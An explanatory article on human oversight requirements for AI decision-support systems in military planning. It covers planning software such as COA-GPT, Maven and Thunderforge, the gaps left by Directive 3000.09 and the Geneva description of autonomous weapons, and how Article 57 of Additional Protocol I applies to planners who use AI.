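# Human Oversight Requirements for AI in Military Planning and Strategic Recommendation

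## How AI enters military planning and what human oversight means

Human oversight requirements for AI in military planning are rules about what a person must know, check or approve before an armed force acts on a computer's output. They concern decision-support systems, which analyse data and offer assessments, predictions or recommendations to the person making the decision. Military staffs use these systems to sort intelligence, draft and rank plans, and present options to commanders. Most existing rules about keeping a human in charge, and more than ten years of talks at the United Nations, deal instead with autonomous weapon systems, which can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated.

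Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher in international law, explained the engineering difference between decision-making and decision-support systems to an expert panel in The Hague (Woodcock, 2023, *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction*). A decision-making system can connect to the hardware that carries out its decisions, so the whole process can finish without human action. A decision-support system needs a person to act on its output. This difference does not show how strongly the output influences that person.

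### From the mission to the order

Armies plan in a set sequence. In the U.S. Army's *Staff Organization and Operations*, an older manual, the steps are to receive the mission, analyze it, develop courses of action, analyze and compare them, approve one, and produce orders. A course of action is one complete option for carrying out a military task, such as taking a bridge within two days.

The mission arrives from a higher headquarters. The staff (the officers who plan for the commander) collect maps and intelligence, divide up the available time and send a warning order so that subordinate units can start preparing. In mission analysis, they then work out what taking the bridge involves, which troops and guns are available, what the enemy has nearby and what is still unknown. AI has its longest-established uses at this stage. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) lists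 models that recognise tanks, aircraft and soldiers in live sensor feeds, models that sift radio broadcasts, phone calls and emails, and language models that vendors advertise for drafting briefings.

Next the staff develop courses of action, such as a night crossing upstream or a frontal attack behind artillery fire. The US Army Research Laboratory has built COA-GPT, an experimental program that generates these options and lets officers compare them. Officers can draw on a shared map to show what they want, because conveying intent to machines across a scattered team has, according to the program's manager, proved to be a major scientific hurdle. The laboratory took COA-GPT to the Army's largest experimental exercise, at Fort Irwin in California, in July 2026. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), published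 during the exercise, sets a goal of cutting planning time from days or hours to seconds but gives no measurements.

Officers then wargame each option, which the manual calls "analysis". They play it through move by move against the enemy's likely responses and note where it fails. Building a computer simulation for this has traditionally taken specialists weeks of coding. AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little prompting, can build one in hours, according to Newsroom America's *Breaking Defense Highlights Agentic AI for Faster Military Mission Planning* (2026), a second-hand summary of an item promoting an eBook by the contractor Scale AI.

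After the wargame, the staff score the surviving options against criteria such as speed, risk and expected losses, and recommend one. Software can also produce this ranking. Jurriaan van Diggelen, a Dutch specialist in human-machine teaming who spoke on the panel in The Hague, contrasted a system that shows only its top-scoring action with one that sets out the pros and cons of several. Van Diggelen argued that the fuller display lets users be more critical and overcome the machine's mistakes. The commander then approves, amends or rejects the recommendation, and the staff write the orders, which language models can also draft.

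The commander approves a plan in the sixth of the seven planning steps. By then, the staff have settled which facts to consider, which options exist and how each fared in the wargame. If software did part of that work, it helped limit the commander's choice. A commander choosing the better of two river crossings has no reason to think about a third that nobody proposed. Human staffs have always narrowed the choice too, but a commander can ask a staff officer why they dropped an option. Whether software can give an equally good answer depends heavily on the type of software.

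### Tactical, operational and strategic levels

Soldiers distinguish the tactical level of single engagements, the operational level of campaigns, and the strategic level of national decisions about war and its aims. At the tactical level, a program might suggest which weapon to use against a gun position, based on the target's location, each weapon's effects and the risk to nearby civilians. At the operational level, software might divide aircraft and fuel among the forces in a theatre of war. At the strategic level, it might simulate how a rival government would respond to a troop deployment.

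Less is publicly known about the use of AI at the strategic level than at the operational and tactical levels. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) reviewed what was known up to September 2024 and found few details of strategic use; most reported cases were operational or tactical. The review is now two years old, and at least one American project, Thunderforge, has since included "strategic assessment" among its stated purposes.

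The levels also overlap in practice. Nadibaidze and colleagues use the phrase "cascading effect" to describe how a choice made far from any target affects the use of force. For example, a program that schedules the transport of ammunition and troops does not select targets, but it affects which attacks a commander can mount next week. An oversight rule limited to targeting software would not cover this program, while a rule covering everything with a cascading effect would include a large share of the computers in a headquarters. This is one reason the scope of such a rule is hard to define.

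### Describing, predicting and recommending

Nadibaidze and colleagues also sort decision-support systems by their main function. Descriptive systems collect, organise and present data, such as the known positions of enemy vehicles. Predictive systems use patterns in past data to estimate what is likely. An early example was Skynet, a US National Security Agency programme that reportedly used machine learning on phone metadata from Pakistan's mobile network to score people, with a high score marking someone as a suspected courier for a terrorist organisation. The scores were probably only one factor in choosing targets for drone strikes, but they show how a statistical estimate about a person can enter a decision about using force. Systems that recommend, such as COA-GPT, propose an action.

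Many products do more than one of these things, and the boundaries between the categories are unclear. The Maven Smart System, the US military's main platform for fusing battlefield data, presents information from many sources in one interface. Nadibaidze points out in *Do AI Decision Support Systems 'Support' Humans in Military Decision-Making* that it also highlights potential targets. A highlighted dot on a map contains an inference about what the object is and whether it deserves attention, even though it looks like description.

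The distinction between describing and recommending still matters because it affects how many people might notice a mistake. Gregor Pavlin, a scientist at the defence company Thales, told the panel in The Hague that when software detects objects in satellite images, the information passes to human decision-makers who can catch errors. When a machine selects actions, Pavlin said, there is far less of a human buffer. Pavlin also thought that the systems of early 2023 could describe a situation much more easily than they could recommend an action. That judgement may be out of date, since software that drafts whole courses of action has become more common, but the argument about the buffer does not depend on it.

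### From decision trees to Thunderforge

Decision-support systems go back to the 1970s. Wood and colleagues describe the early ones as intricate decision trees, in effect long chains of if-then questions, to which developers gradually added knowledge of the subject. Such rule-based software always gives the same output for the same input. For example, a program might calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and an officer who doubts the result can redo the calculation on paper.

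With machine learning, developers stopped writing all the rules by hand and instead exposed programs to large quantities of data, from which the programs extract statistical patterns. Even specialists often find it hard to follow how such a program gets from input to output. The Pentagon's best-known machine learning venture, Project Maven, began in April 2017 because drones over the Middle East had gathered far more video than analysts could watch. By 2019 they had gathered over four million hours of it. Thousands of people helped label and prepare the data. By the end of 2017 the system was supporting intelligence units in operations against the Islamic State. Google, an early partner, let its contract lapse after employees protested in 2018, and the project continued without it.

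Language models added the ability to summarise reports, draft briefings and answer questions typed in ordinary English, and agents built on them can string such tasks together. Older techniques are still used alongside them. Palantir's MetaConstellation, as Wood and colleagues describe it from the company's own claims, combines image recognition, language processing, a plain-language query box and alerts triggered by rules the user sets. A single product can therefore contain some parts that an officer can check line by line and others that nobody can. For this reason, Wood and colleagues advise naming the particular system when regulating or criticising it, rather than referring to "AI" in general. This matters for oversight because a duty to understand how the software reached its answer is easy to meet for a fuel calculation but may be impossible to meet for a neural network with billions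 of parameters.

The Maven Smart System, the Palantir platform associated with Project Maven, is the largest system in use today for which figures are public. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior Pentagon official who said it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran had begun. In March, Deputy Defence Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that it become a program of record, a permanent programme with its own place in the budget, by the end of the fiscal year. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps began widening access on 1 October under an expanded licence.

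Thunderforge is aimed more directly at planning. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, awarded Scale AI a prototype contract that included software from Anduril and Microsoft (DefenseScoop, 2025). The American headquarters for the Indo-Pacific and Europe were to be the first users. According to Defense One (2025), the system would use language models, simulations and wargames between software agents for campaign development, resource allocation across a theatre and strategic assessment.

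Thunderforge's present state is harder to establish. Newsroom America's October 2026 summary reports that it is deployed at both headquarters and says "independent testing" showed that planning teams finished mission analysis 36 per cent faster, with output at least as good as that of control groups. The summary describes the tester as a leading defence research organisation but does not name it. Scale AI's advertisement, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, applies the same percentage to "strategic and operational planning time". Mission analysis is only one of seven planning steps, so a 36 per cent saving there does not imply the same saving across the whole process. Until the study is published, the figure is best treated as a vendor's claim.

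The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) says that Agent Network, a newer and broader programme, runs "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it). The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, issued in June 2026 under the Defense Department's new name, promises agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". According to the release, the agents do not select or strike targets on their own, and commanders remain in charge of every decision. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, reported continuing concern about the power and governance of such agents. In November,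 the office behind the project became the Super Intelligence Office, according to Newsroom America.

### In the loop, on the loop, control and judgment

People who discuss oversight use a small stock of terms, nearly all of which entered military debate through arguments about weapons.

| Term | Meaning | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | The system cannot act until a person approves | Control engineering; scholars and campaigners brought it into the weapons debate |
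| Human on the loop | The system acts unless a supervising person stops it | As above |
| Meaningful human control | A person must understand and be able to direct the use of force | Campaigning: the British organisation Article 36 launched the phrase in 2013, and many states now support it |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | People must be able to exercise judgment over the use of force, to a degree that varies with the circumstances; a human in the loop is not itself a requirement | United States weapons policy, since 2012 |

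A commander is in the loop when a headquarters issues no order without the commander's signature. If software reroutes supply convoys by itself but a logistics officer can override it, the officer is on the loop. One planning process can use both arrangements. MeriTalk describes the agents in Agent Network as "human-supervised", which suggests that people are on the loop while the agents scan and summarise, and that a commander is in the loop at the end.

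Terms such as "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe a person's position but not what the person can do there. Nadibaidze and colleagues, drawing on research into weapons, warn that having a human in or on the loop does not guarantee any particular quality of involvement. They add a problem specific to planning, which is that several linked systems and several people usually contribute to one decision. It can be unclear which of those people is "the human", or which of them saw enough information to object.

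Speakers in The Hague differed on whether "meaningful human control" applies any better beyond autonomous weapons. Neil Davison, of the International Committee of the Red Cross, valued the focus on it as an anchor for people's legal and ethical duties in war. Klonowska thought the concept had serious limitations outside autonomous weapons. Klonowska argued that it relies on a person judging independently of the machine, when in practice nobody can separate the machine's influence from the person's own thinking. It also invites a yes-or-no answer, although an officer with five hours to use a system will deal with it quite differently from an officer with one hour.

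Klonowska's argument about the word "control" is the stronger one, because a recommendation does nothing until someone acts on it, so there is little in it to control. Davison's practical suggestions are still sound, but they concern judgment: the user should be able to cross-check the output against other information, know from testing where the system fails, and have time to deliberate. Davison also gave the clearest account of why a person's judgment is needed. A program that detects the shape of a tank provides only a technical stand-in for the legal judgment that attacking it at that moment is lawful. Someone who can consider the behaviour of the people there and the presence of civilians still has to make that judgment. "Judgment" therefore suits planning better than "control", though it is vaguer and harder to inspect.

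A commander can sign every order without having had the time or information to decide otherwise, so human approval does not by itself ensure oversight. Time matters because the aim of AI in command, according to officers in the U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*, is human decisions "at machine speed". Yet officials tend to treat the question of oversight as settled because a person makes the final choice. Frank Whitworth, when director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, called the Maven Smart System a "tool for decision-making, not a decision-maker". Nadibaidze, who reports the remark, says decision support is not a formal topic in the UN talks on autonomous weapons for a similar reason: in theory, humans are already making the decisions. On that reasoning, decision-support systems have human oversight by definition, since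 a program that acted without a person would no longer be one.

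## Where the rules on autonomous weapons stop

Officials who reason this way can point to the US Department of Defense's policy *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which officials call Directive 3000.09, and to the description of a lethal autonomous weapon system that government experts adopted in Geneva in September 2026. Both deal with weapons, and most software that only advises falls outside them. The exact boundary depends on a few words in each text.

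### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The Pentagon issued the directive in January 2023 to replace a 2012 edition, and a 2026 order calls for another revision. The directive applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, lethal or not, from design and purchase to use in combat. Its exclusions include cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, mines, and autonomous or semi-autonomous "systems that are not weapon systems". Planning software normally belongs in that last group. The directive does not define "weapon system" itself, but its glossary refers readers to the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms.

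The central rule for covered weapons is the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which several design requirements make more specific. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get further input from the operator. Trained operators must find its controls easy to understand, and the relevant staff must be able to audit its technology and data sources. The armed services must also test the weapon in realistic conditions, train the people who use it and have lawyers review it.

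Some autonomous weapons also need a senior review. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development. A second approval is required before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. Among other things, the reviewers check that the design allows for human judgment "in the envisioned planning and employment processes for the weapon". "Planning" here refers only to the process in which people prepare to use a weapon. The deputy secretary can waive the whole review in cases of urgent military need.

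### Why there is no general human-in-the-loop rule

American officers have at times described this policy as stricter than it is. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official, gave two examples in a 2022 paper for the Washington think tank CSIS, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said that policy required a human in the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. Two months later General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, said much the same about lethal effects on people. Allen wrote that the directive contains no such requirement and does not use the phrase "human in the loop". The 2023 edition did not add such a requirement, and it dropped the word "human" before "operator" in the definition of an autonomous weapon, though the glossary still defines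 an operator as a person.

Missile defence explains much of this. The Patriot missile and the Navy's Close-In Weapon System, both in service since the 1980s, can detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any human. If a person had to approve every shot, such weapons would be of little use against a large salvo. The directive therefore permits them and exempts them from senior review, provided that an operator supervises them, that they defend against time-critical or saturation attacks, and that they fire at objects rather than people. People exercise their judgment mostly beforehand, when they decide where to put the weapon, what it may fire at and when to switch it on. Allen adds that the policy left room for new autonomous weapons in case future threats made them desirable.

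The officers' mistake is understandable. According to Allen, as of 2022 no part of the Pentagon had tried to take a weapon through the senior review. An officer who had only worked with weapons that rely on a person to select targets could easily mistake that practice for a rule.

### Semi-autonomous weapons and stand-alone software

The directive classes weapons of that kind as semi-autonomous, meaning that they are intended to engage only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The definition still allows the weapon's software to find, track and identify potential targets, to handle "cuing potential targets to operators" and "prioritizing selected targets", and to determine when to fire, so long as the operator keeps control over the decision to select targets.

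Targeting software in a headquarters also cues and prioritises targets, but the definition covers these as functions of a weapon system. A tank sight that highlights enemy vehicles for the gunner clearly qualifies. It is much less clear whether the definition covers a program on a server that highlights vehicles for an entire corps and passes a list to officers, who then choose among tanks, guns and aircraft.

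Whether the directive covers the headquarters program may depend on what the term "weapon system" includes. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, surveyed military manuals and concluded in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that the term means a weapon together with the equipment directly necessary for it to work, such as launchers, sensors and communications links. A US Army regulation similarly refers to components "required for its operation". On this reading, the directive does not cover the headquarters program, because the guns can fire without it.

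The answer becomes less certain once engineers connect the program to a launcher. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), 2025) describes experimental programmes that link such software to real-time fire control, so that it can cue a weapon automatically. Whether the directive covers an algorithm could then depend on how engineers have connected it.

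The classification determines whether the directive's rules on realistic testing, understandable displays and operator training apply. Senior review is not required either way, because semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from it. Software outside the directive is still subject to the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which are worded to cover the department's AI capabilities in general but are much less specific than the directive.

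The glossary's definition of target selection also leaves a gap. It covers identifying a target, or a specific group of targets, "for engagement". If a program ranks fifty vehicles and an operator approves the first ten, the operator has selected them under this definition. The definition doesn't require the operator to review them for any minimum time or to have any particular information. The general standard of human judgment might fill that gap for a weapon, but nothing in the directive fills it for a stand-alone program.

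### The Geneva wording

The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), which works in Geneva under a treaty on conventional weapons, adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, EJIL: Talk!, 2026) sets out the report's wording, which describes such a system as a combination of weapons and other technology "operating together". The combination must be able to carry out every step of "identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with deadly effect and without a human operator intervening.

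This is a working description, and states could still change it when negotiating a treaty. In August, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had asked them not to narrow the draft version, which the ICRC considered workable. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) calls the adopted text a sufficient foundation for negotiations. The question of whether to negotiate then went to the CCW's review conference in November.

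Software that only makes recommendations does not fit this description. The combination has to include a weapon, and a program that produces a list is not one. It also has to engage the target, which means carrying out the attack. The "and" before "engaging" makes this a requirement, so a system that identifies and selects targets but leaves the attack to someone else has only two of the three abilities. According to Sari, drafts varied in how they joined "identify" and "select", but no version put to the group made engagement optional. Finally, if an operator has to act on the recommendation, a human has intervened.

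The phrase "operating together" is the weak point. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which suggested that a component counted only if the weapon needed it. A weather station may send data to a missile battery, for example, but the battery can fire without the data. The group's chair said the new phrase means the same thing. Sari doubts this, because many parts of a network of sensors, analysis software and weapons can operate together without any one being essential. The text also refers to what a combination is "capable of", so a literal reading could cover an analysis program simply because it might feed information to an autonomous weapon. EJIL: Talk! leaves open whether states intended this. It would be a strange way to bring decision support under the rules, since coverage would depend on what else was on the network.

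An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called on states to prevent and mitigate automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The measure applied only to autonomous weapons and left out advisory software, even though automation bias is most obvious when a person reads a machine's recommendation and decides whether to follow it.

### One strike, four systems

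Suppose a government is considering a strike on a neighbour's mobile missile launchers. Ministers consult a language model about whether to strike. A headquarters uses a planning tool to draft options for the campaign, and a targeting cell uses software to rank the launchers its analysts have found. A crew then releases a munition that searches a valley and attacks any launcher matching a stored profile. The table applies the directive as if the country were the United States.

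| System | Does Directive 3000.09 apply? | Does the Geneva description apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Munition that picks its own target | Yes, with senior review: it can "select and engage targets" without further operator input | Yes: it is a weapon "identifying, selecting, and engaging" without human intervention |
| Software that ranks targets for an operator | Yes, as a semi-autonomous weapon, if it is part of a weapon system; if it stands alone, probably not | No, so long as it stops at the list: it does not engage, and a person intervenes |
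| Tool that drafts campaign options | No: it is among the "systems that are not weapon systems" | No: it includes no weapon and engages nothing |
| Model that advises the cabinet | No, for the same reason; the directive also binds only the Defense Department | No: it includes no weapon and engages nothing |

Under the directive, loading a target profile does not count as choosing the munition's targets, because the glossary does not accept a type of target, such as a particular model of tank, as a "specific target group". Under a note in the December 2025 Geneva draft, a system likewise still counts as an autonomous weapon even if an operator sets the parameters of its targets. But if the crew sends the munition against one launcher they have already found, it is semi-autonomous under the directive, and a Geneva draft of June 2026 would have excluded it too.

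The two texts can differ on only one of the four, the ranking software. The directive covers it if it is built into a launch vehicle, but the Geneva description still leaves it out because an operator chooses the target. A change of settings can alter that. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the Patriot, which in manual mode waits for an operator to engage but in "auto-fire" mode fires on its own. They conclude that a system's category can depend as much on its configuration and orders as on its design. The directive handles this reasonably well for weapons, because a weapon with both modes counts as autonomous in determining whether it needs senior review. No similar rule exists for a stand-alone program whose recommendations operators have started to approve automatically.

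The campaign tool could propose which launchers to hit, on which day and with what aircraft, and still fall outside both texts. It could be covered only under the literal reading of "operating together", and only if its output fed a network containing an autonomous weapon. Even that argument is far-fetched for the cabinet's model, although the model's advice could affect whether any munition is launched.

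### What carries over from weapons to decision support

Blanchard and Bruun compared autonomous weapons with AI decision support in detail, but only for targeting, so their comparison largely leaves out the campaign tool and the cabinet's model. They divide targeting into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets, carrying out the mission and assessing the results. Autonomous weapons work only in the mission phase, while decision-support systems can be used in all four. However, Blanchard and Bruun thought meaningful support for setting goals was still mostly an aspiration in mid-2025.

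Much of the debate about autonomous weapons also applies to AI decision support. Both technologies can fail unpredictably when data are poor or conditions differ from those they were designed for, and users may be unable to see why. In both cases, the law of armed conflict places its duties on people, who cannot pass them to a machine. Accountability is difficult to establish for both because developers, data specialists, commanders and operators all contribute to the result. More than ten years of argument about how much a person must understand and foresee is therefore useful for decision support as well.

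Autonomous weapons and ranking software differ mainly in how their errors cause harm. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a bus for a launcher, it attacks the bus unless something stops it. If ranking software makes the same mistake, people die only if an officer believes it and acts on it. Safeguards for the weapon are limits on its targets, area and running time, and a way to switch it off. Safeguards for the software depend on whether officers can question, correct or ignore what it shows them.

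The legal worry differs in the same way. With a weapon, the worry is that a commander's assessment may be out of date by the time it strikes, whereas with decision support it is how far the commander may rely on the machine to make the assessment. Blanchard and Bruun note that this second question had not been prominent in the weapons debate. It matters more for planning, and solving the problem of autonomous weapons would not answer it.

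### Does a person still decide?

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn defend the current boundary of the rules in *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in October 2026. Horowitz oversaw the revision of the directive at the Pentagon, and Kahn advised there. They distinguish the decision to begin an operation, the targeting process within it, and the use of particular weapons against the resulting targets. They write that decision-support systems help with the targeting process and "are not weapon systems". Humans then decide whether to go ahead and pass the targets to weapon operators, whose weapons may or may not be autonomous.

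The defence is convincing as an argument about what a weapon is, and there are practical reasons to keep the categories apart. The December 2025 Geneva draft would have had states confine an autonomous weapon to a defined perimeter, limit the number of its engagements and make sure they can deactivate it in time. These measures can't sensibly be applied to a briefing paper. A definition wide enough to cover everything that informs an attack would also cover Sari's weather station.

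It is weaker as an argument that nothing more is needed. Blanchard and Bruun warn that speed and automation bias together can turn decision support into "de facto" autonomous weapons, with an operator who passively approves what the system recommends. Their example is Habsora, or "the Gospel", which Israel has reportedly used in Gaza to recommend targets. A person formally authorises each strike, but the process is reportedly set up to move quickly from recommendation to attack. They argue that without well-designed checks, such a system could in effect automate targeting decisions. Horowitz and Kahn's three stages would still describe such a system accurately, because a human decision would still come between the target list and the weapon's use.

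Reports about one secret system cannot establish how often this happens. The comparison with an autonomous weapon also fits ranked target lists well, since one quick approval may lead directly to an attack, but it fits campaign plans and cabinet advice poorly. Staffs and ministers usually have longer to argue and can ask for other options. In those settings, the software is more likely to determine the decision by leaving out an option or making one look safer than it is, even though the people who approve the result may have deliberated for days.

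## What the law of armed conflict asks of people who plan with AI

The law of armed conflict, or international humanitarian law, applies to people who plan attacks whether or not their software counts as a weapon. Its main rules on attacks are in *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 57 places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", so a staff officer who drafts a strike plan with a language model has the same duties as one who drafts it without one.

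### Who has to take precautions

Article 57 applies to those who "plan or decide", so staff officers have duties of their own and can't leave everything to the commander who signs. It sets no minimum rank, but some parties to the treaty have declared that certain precautions apply only at or above a particular level of command. A speaker at a Sanremo roundtable of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (2021) saw no reason to read the text that way, and said the duty depends on a person's authority and practical ability to take precautions.

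Several people can meet that test for a single attack. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) describes how Israel reportedly uses Lavender, a program that marks people as suspected members of armed groups. Analysts check whether each person is a lawful target, senior intelligence officers make the final choice, and others settle when, where and how to strike, so all of them plan or decide upon the attack.

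Article 57 does not make clear whether engineers count as planners. Klonowska told the University of Amsterdam (2026) that engineers work alongside commanders and constantly update the interface, data and models. An engineer who lowers the score a vehicle needs to appear on a target list can cause or prevent mistakes, but normally has no authority over any attack.

More than 170 states, including China and Russia, are parties to the protocol, but the United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Turkey and Iran are not. These six countries are still bound by customary law, which consists of practices that states generally follow because they accept them as law. The ICRC's online casebook matches the duties in Article 57 to rules 15 to 21 of its study of customary law. A government can dispute the ICRC's wording of a customary rule more easily than the text of a treaty it has ratified.

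### Verifying the target

Planners must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it, in the circumstances at the time, offers a definite military advantage. Planners considering a strike on a suspected missile launcher therefore need to know what the object is and whether it still has a military role.

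Software can supply a location, a classification and a confidence score. The ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* gives the example of a system that reports 85 per cent confidence that a vehicle is an enemy battle tank and recommends long-range artillery. If such scores are accurate, about 15 of every 100 vehicles flagged at that level will be something else. The score also does not cover the whole legal question, since a disused launcher outside a museum might look identical to a working one.

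The treaty sets no percentage that counts as verification. When in doubt, however, attackers must presume that a person is a civilian and that an object is not contributing to military action, as Leah West (2024) explains in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*. West, a Canadian legal scholar and former army officer, thinks software could handle this rule well because most AI systems already work with probabilities, and programmers could weight them heavily towards a civilian finding.

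West also says that before commanders rely on AI for targeting, they should know how many doubtful people and objects are in the area, how well the system tells them apart, how often its data are updated, and how it weighs old information against new. A vendor's overall accuracy figure does not provide this information for a specific place and time.

The ICRC considers that relying solely on one system's output is unlikely to satisfy the law. In The Hague, its representative Neil Davison suggested cross-checking, which works only if the second source is independent. If two programs use the same outdated satellite image, their agreement is almost no evidence that either is right.

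How much checking the law requires depends on what "feasible" means. During the treaty negotiations, some states took it to mean whatever was practically possible in the circumstances, including those relevant to military success. According to West, the published commentary on the treaty treats the reference to military success as too broad, because it could put the mission ahead of humanitarian duties. AI makes this disagreement more pressing. An officer under fire may have only seconds to check a target, but a headquarters that has set a faster pace to match its software has a weaker excuse for skipping the check. However, the treaty doesn't address time pressure that an attacker creates for itself.

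Verification continues after the commander approves the plan, because attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective. Someone therefore has to keep watching the target area after the software has produced its list.

### Choosing how to attack

Planners must also take all feasible precautions in choosing means and methods of attack, to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. If several targets offer a similar military advantage, planners must choose the one they can probably attack with the least danger to civilians. Both duties require planners to know the alternatives.

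Programs that generate courses of action can find a safer weapon or angle of approach that a tired staff would miss. Zhou, a legal adviser at the ICRC, and Greipl, a researcher at the Geneva Academy, wrote in 2024 that AI performs well on clearly defined tasks such as deciding which weapon to use. It could recommend the means of attack that best avoid civilian harm.

The same programs can also hide the option that is safest for civilians. If software ranks options by speed, risk to the force and expected losses, and nobody has added civilian harm to the criteria, that option may come fifth or never appear. Planners therefore need to know what the software was set to optimize and which options it discarded. Picking the least harmful of three options does not meet the duty if a fourth, which planners could feasibly have found, would have done less harm.

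Where's Daddy?, another program that Israel reportedly uses, shows how a recommendation about timing can affect this duty. It tracks people to their homes, and Israel often pairs it with Lavender, reportedly on the reasoning that striking people at home is more effective than striking them in tunnels or bunkers. But families live in homes, so an alert that someone has arrived home also steers officers towards striking where civilians are likely to be. Before acting on it, officers still have to consider whether they could attack somewhere else.

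West argues that the duty to take precautions can also require armed forces to use AI. A state that has software that would improve its identification of targets or its estimates of civilian harm must use it where feasible. If the software does these jobs worse than the available staff, the commander may not rely on it. West's reading of the article is sensible, but it assumes that someone has compared the software with the staff under realistic conditions.

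### Judging proportionality

Planners must refrain from an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". They have to estimate the harm and the advantage, then judge whether the harm is excessive.

Software can help most with estimating harm. According to West, many states already use computer programs to estimate collateral damage. Military advantage is harder to estimate, because the value of destroying a launcher, for example, depends partly on what the commander intends to do next. A program for campaign planning may score a strike by its contribution to winning the war. Planners can't simply reuse that score, because under the treaty, only concrete and direct advantage counts.

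Suppose the software estimates that destroying the launcher would kill four civilians. No fixed ratio determines whether destroying one launcher justifies four deaths. A program trained on past attacks could calculate how closely this attack resembles ones that commanders approved, but those commanders may have been wrong. Its data might also omit a decisive fact, such as that the launcher has run out of missiles. Zhou and Greipl conclude that armed forces cannot convert such evaluations into formulas or numerical values.

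West replies that many cases are much easier than this. At sea or in a desert there may be no civilians nearby, and some targets, such as an advancing column of tanks, offer an overwhelming advantage. In more complex settings, programmers could prevent the system from selecting targets when expected civilian harm exceeds a set limit.

This is a good answer to the claim that software has no place in the assessment, but it doesn't show that software can make the final judgement. A limit of five civilian deaths per launcher would be the same for an empty launcher as for one about to fire on a city. The person who chose five made a legal judgement in advance, without seeing either launcher.

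An attack can pass the proportionality test and still be unlawful. If the attacker could feasibly have used a smaller bomb that would have destroyed the launcher and spared the four civilians, the attacker failed to take a required precaution. Jessica Dorsey (2025), an international lawyer at Utrecht University, argues that armed forces must exhaust such precautions before and during the proportionality assessment. A program that marks an attack as "proportionate" may lead officers to stop looking for a less harmful way to carry it out.

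### Duties further from the attack

Article 57 begins with a duty of "constant care" to spare civilians, which applies to military operations in general. An officer choosing where to cross a river therefore has to consider the village on the bank, even if nobody intends to fire at it. The officer needs to know where civilians live and what they depend on. Zhou and Greipl suggest that AI could help by mapping how pieces of infrastructure connect, so that planners can foresee, for example, that losing one power station would cut off a town's water. They add that armed forces have so far largely neglected this kind of tool.

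The duty of constant care applies widely but specifies little of what an officer must do. The detailed duties apply to attacks because every attack carries a significant risk to civilians, according to *Principle of precautions* from the CCDCOE, the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia. The duties therefore become vaguer as planning moves away from a particular strike, as the table shows for a state party to the protocol.

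| Decision | Duties that apply | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Strike one launcher tonight | All of Article 57, including warning civilians unless circumstances do not permit | How much checking is feasible |
| Draw up targets for the first week | Verification, and choosing the less dangerous of similar targets | Proportionality, until planners know the weapon, the time and who is nearby |
| Assign aircraft and sectors for a campaign | Constant care | Whether this counts as planning "an attack" |
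| Schedule ammunition deliveries | Constant care, at most | What a logistics officer would have to do differently |

A plan that names particular targets is fairly clearly a plan for attacks, even if the staff write it weeks ahead. A campaign plan is harder to classify. If planning software sends only aircraft with heavy bombs to the valley, the officer who later plans the strike has no lighter weapon to choose. That officer may do everything feasible with what is available, and civilians may still die because of an earlier allocation that no detailed duty covered. A different body of law governs the decision to go to war.

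### Informing a judgement or replacing it

Lawyers disagree about whether the treaty requires a human to make these assessments. The ICRC holds that it does. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), Greipl points to "those who plan or decide upon an attack" as one of the few phrases in this body of law that imply a human decision-maker. Others argue that Article 57 prescribes an analysis, which a machine might one day complete as well as a person.

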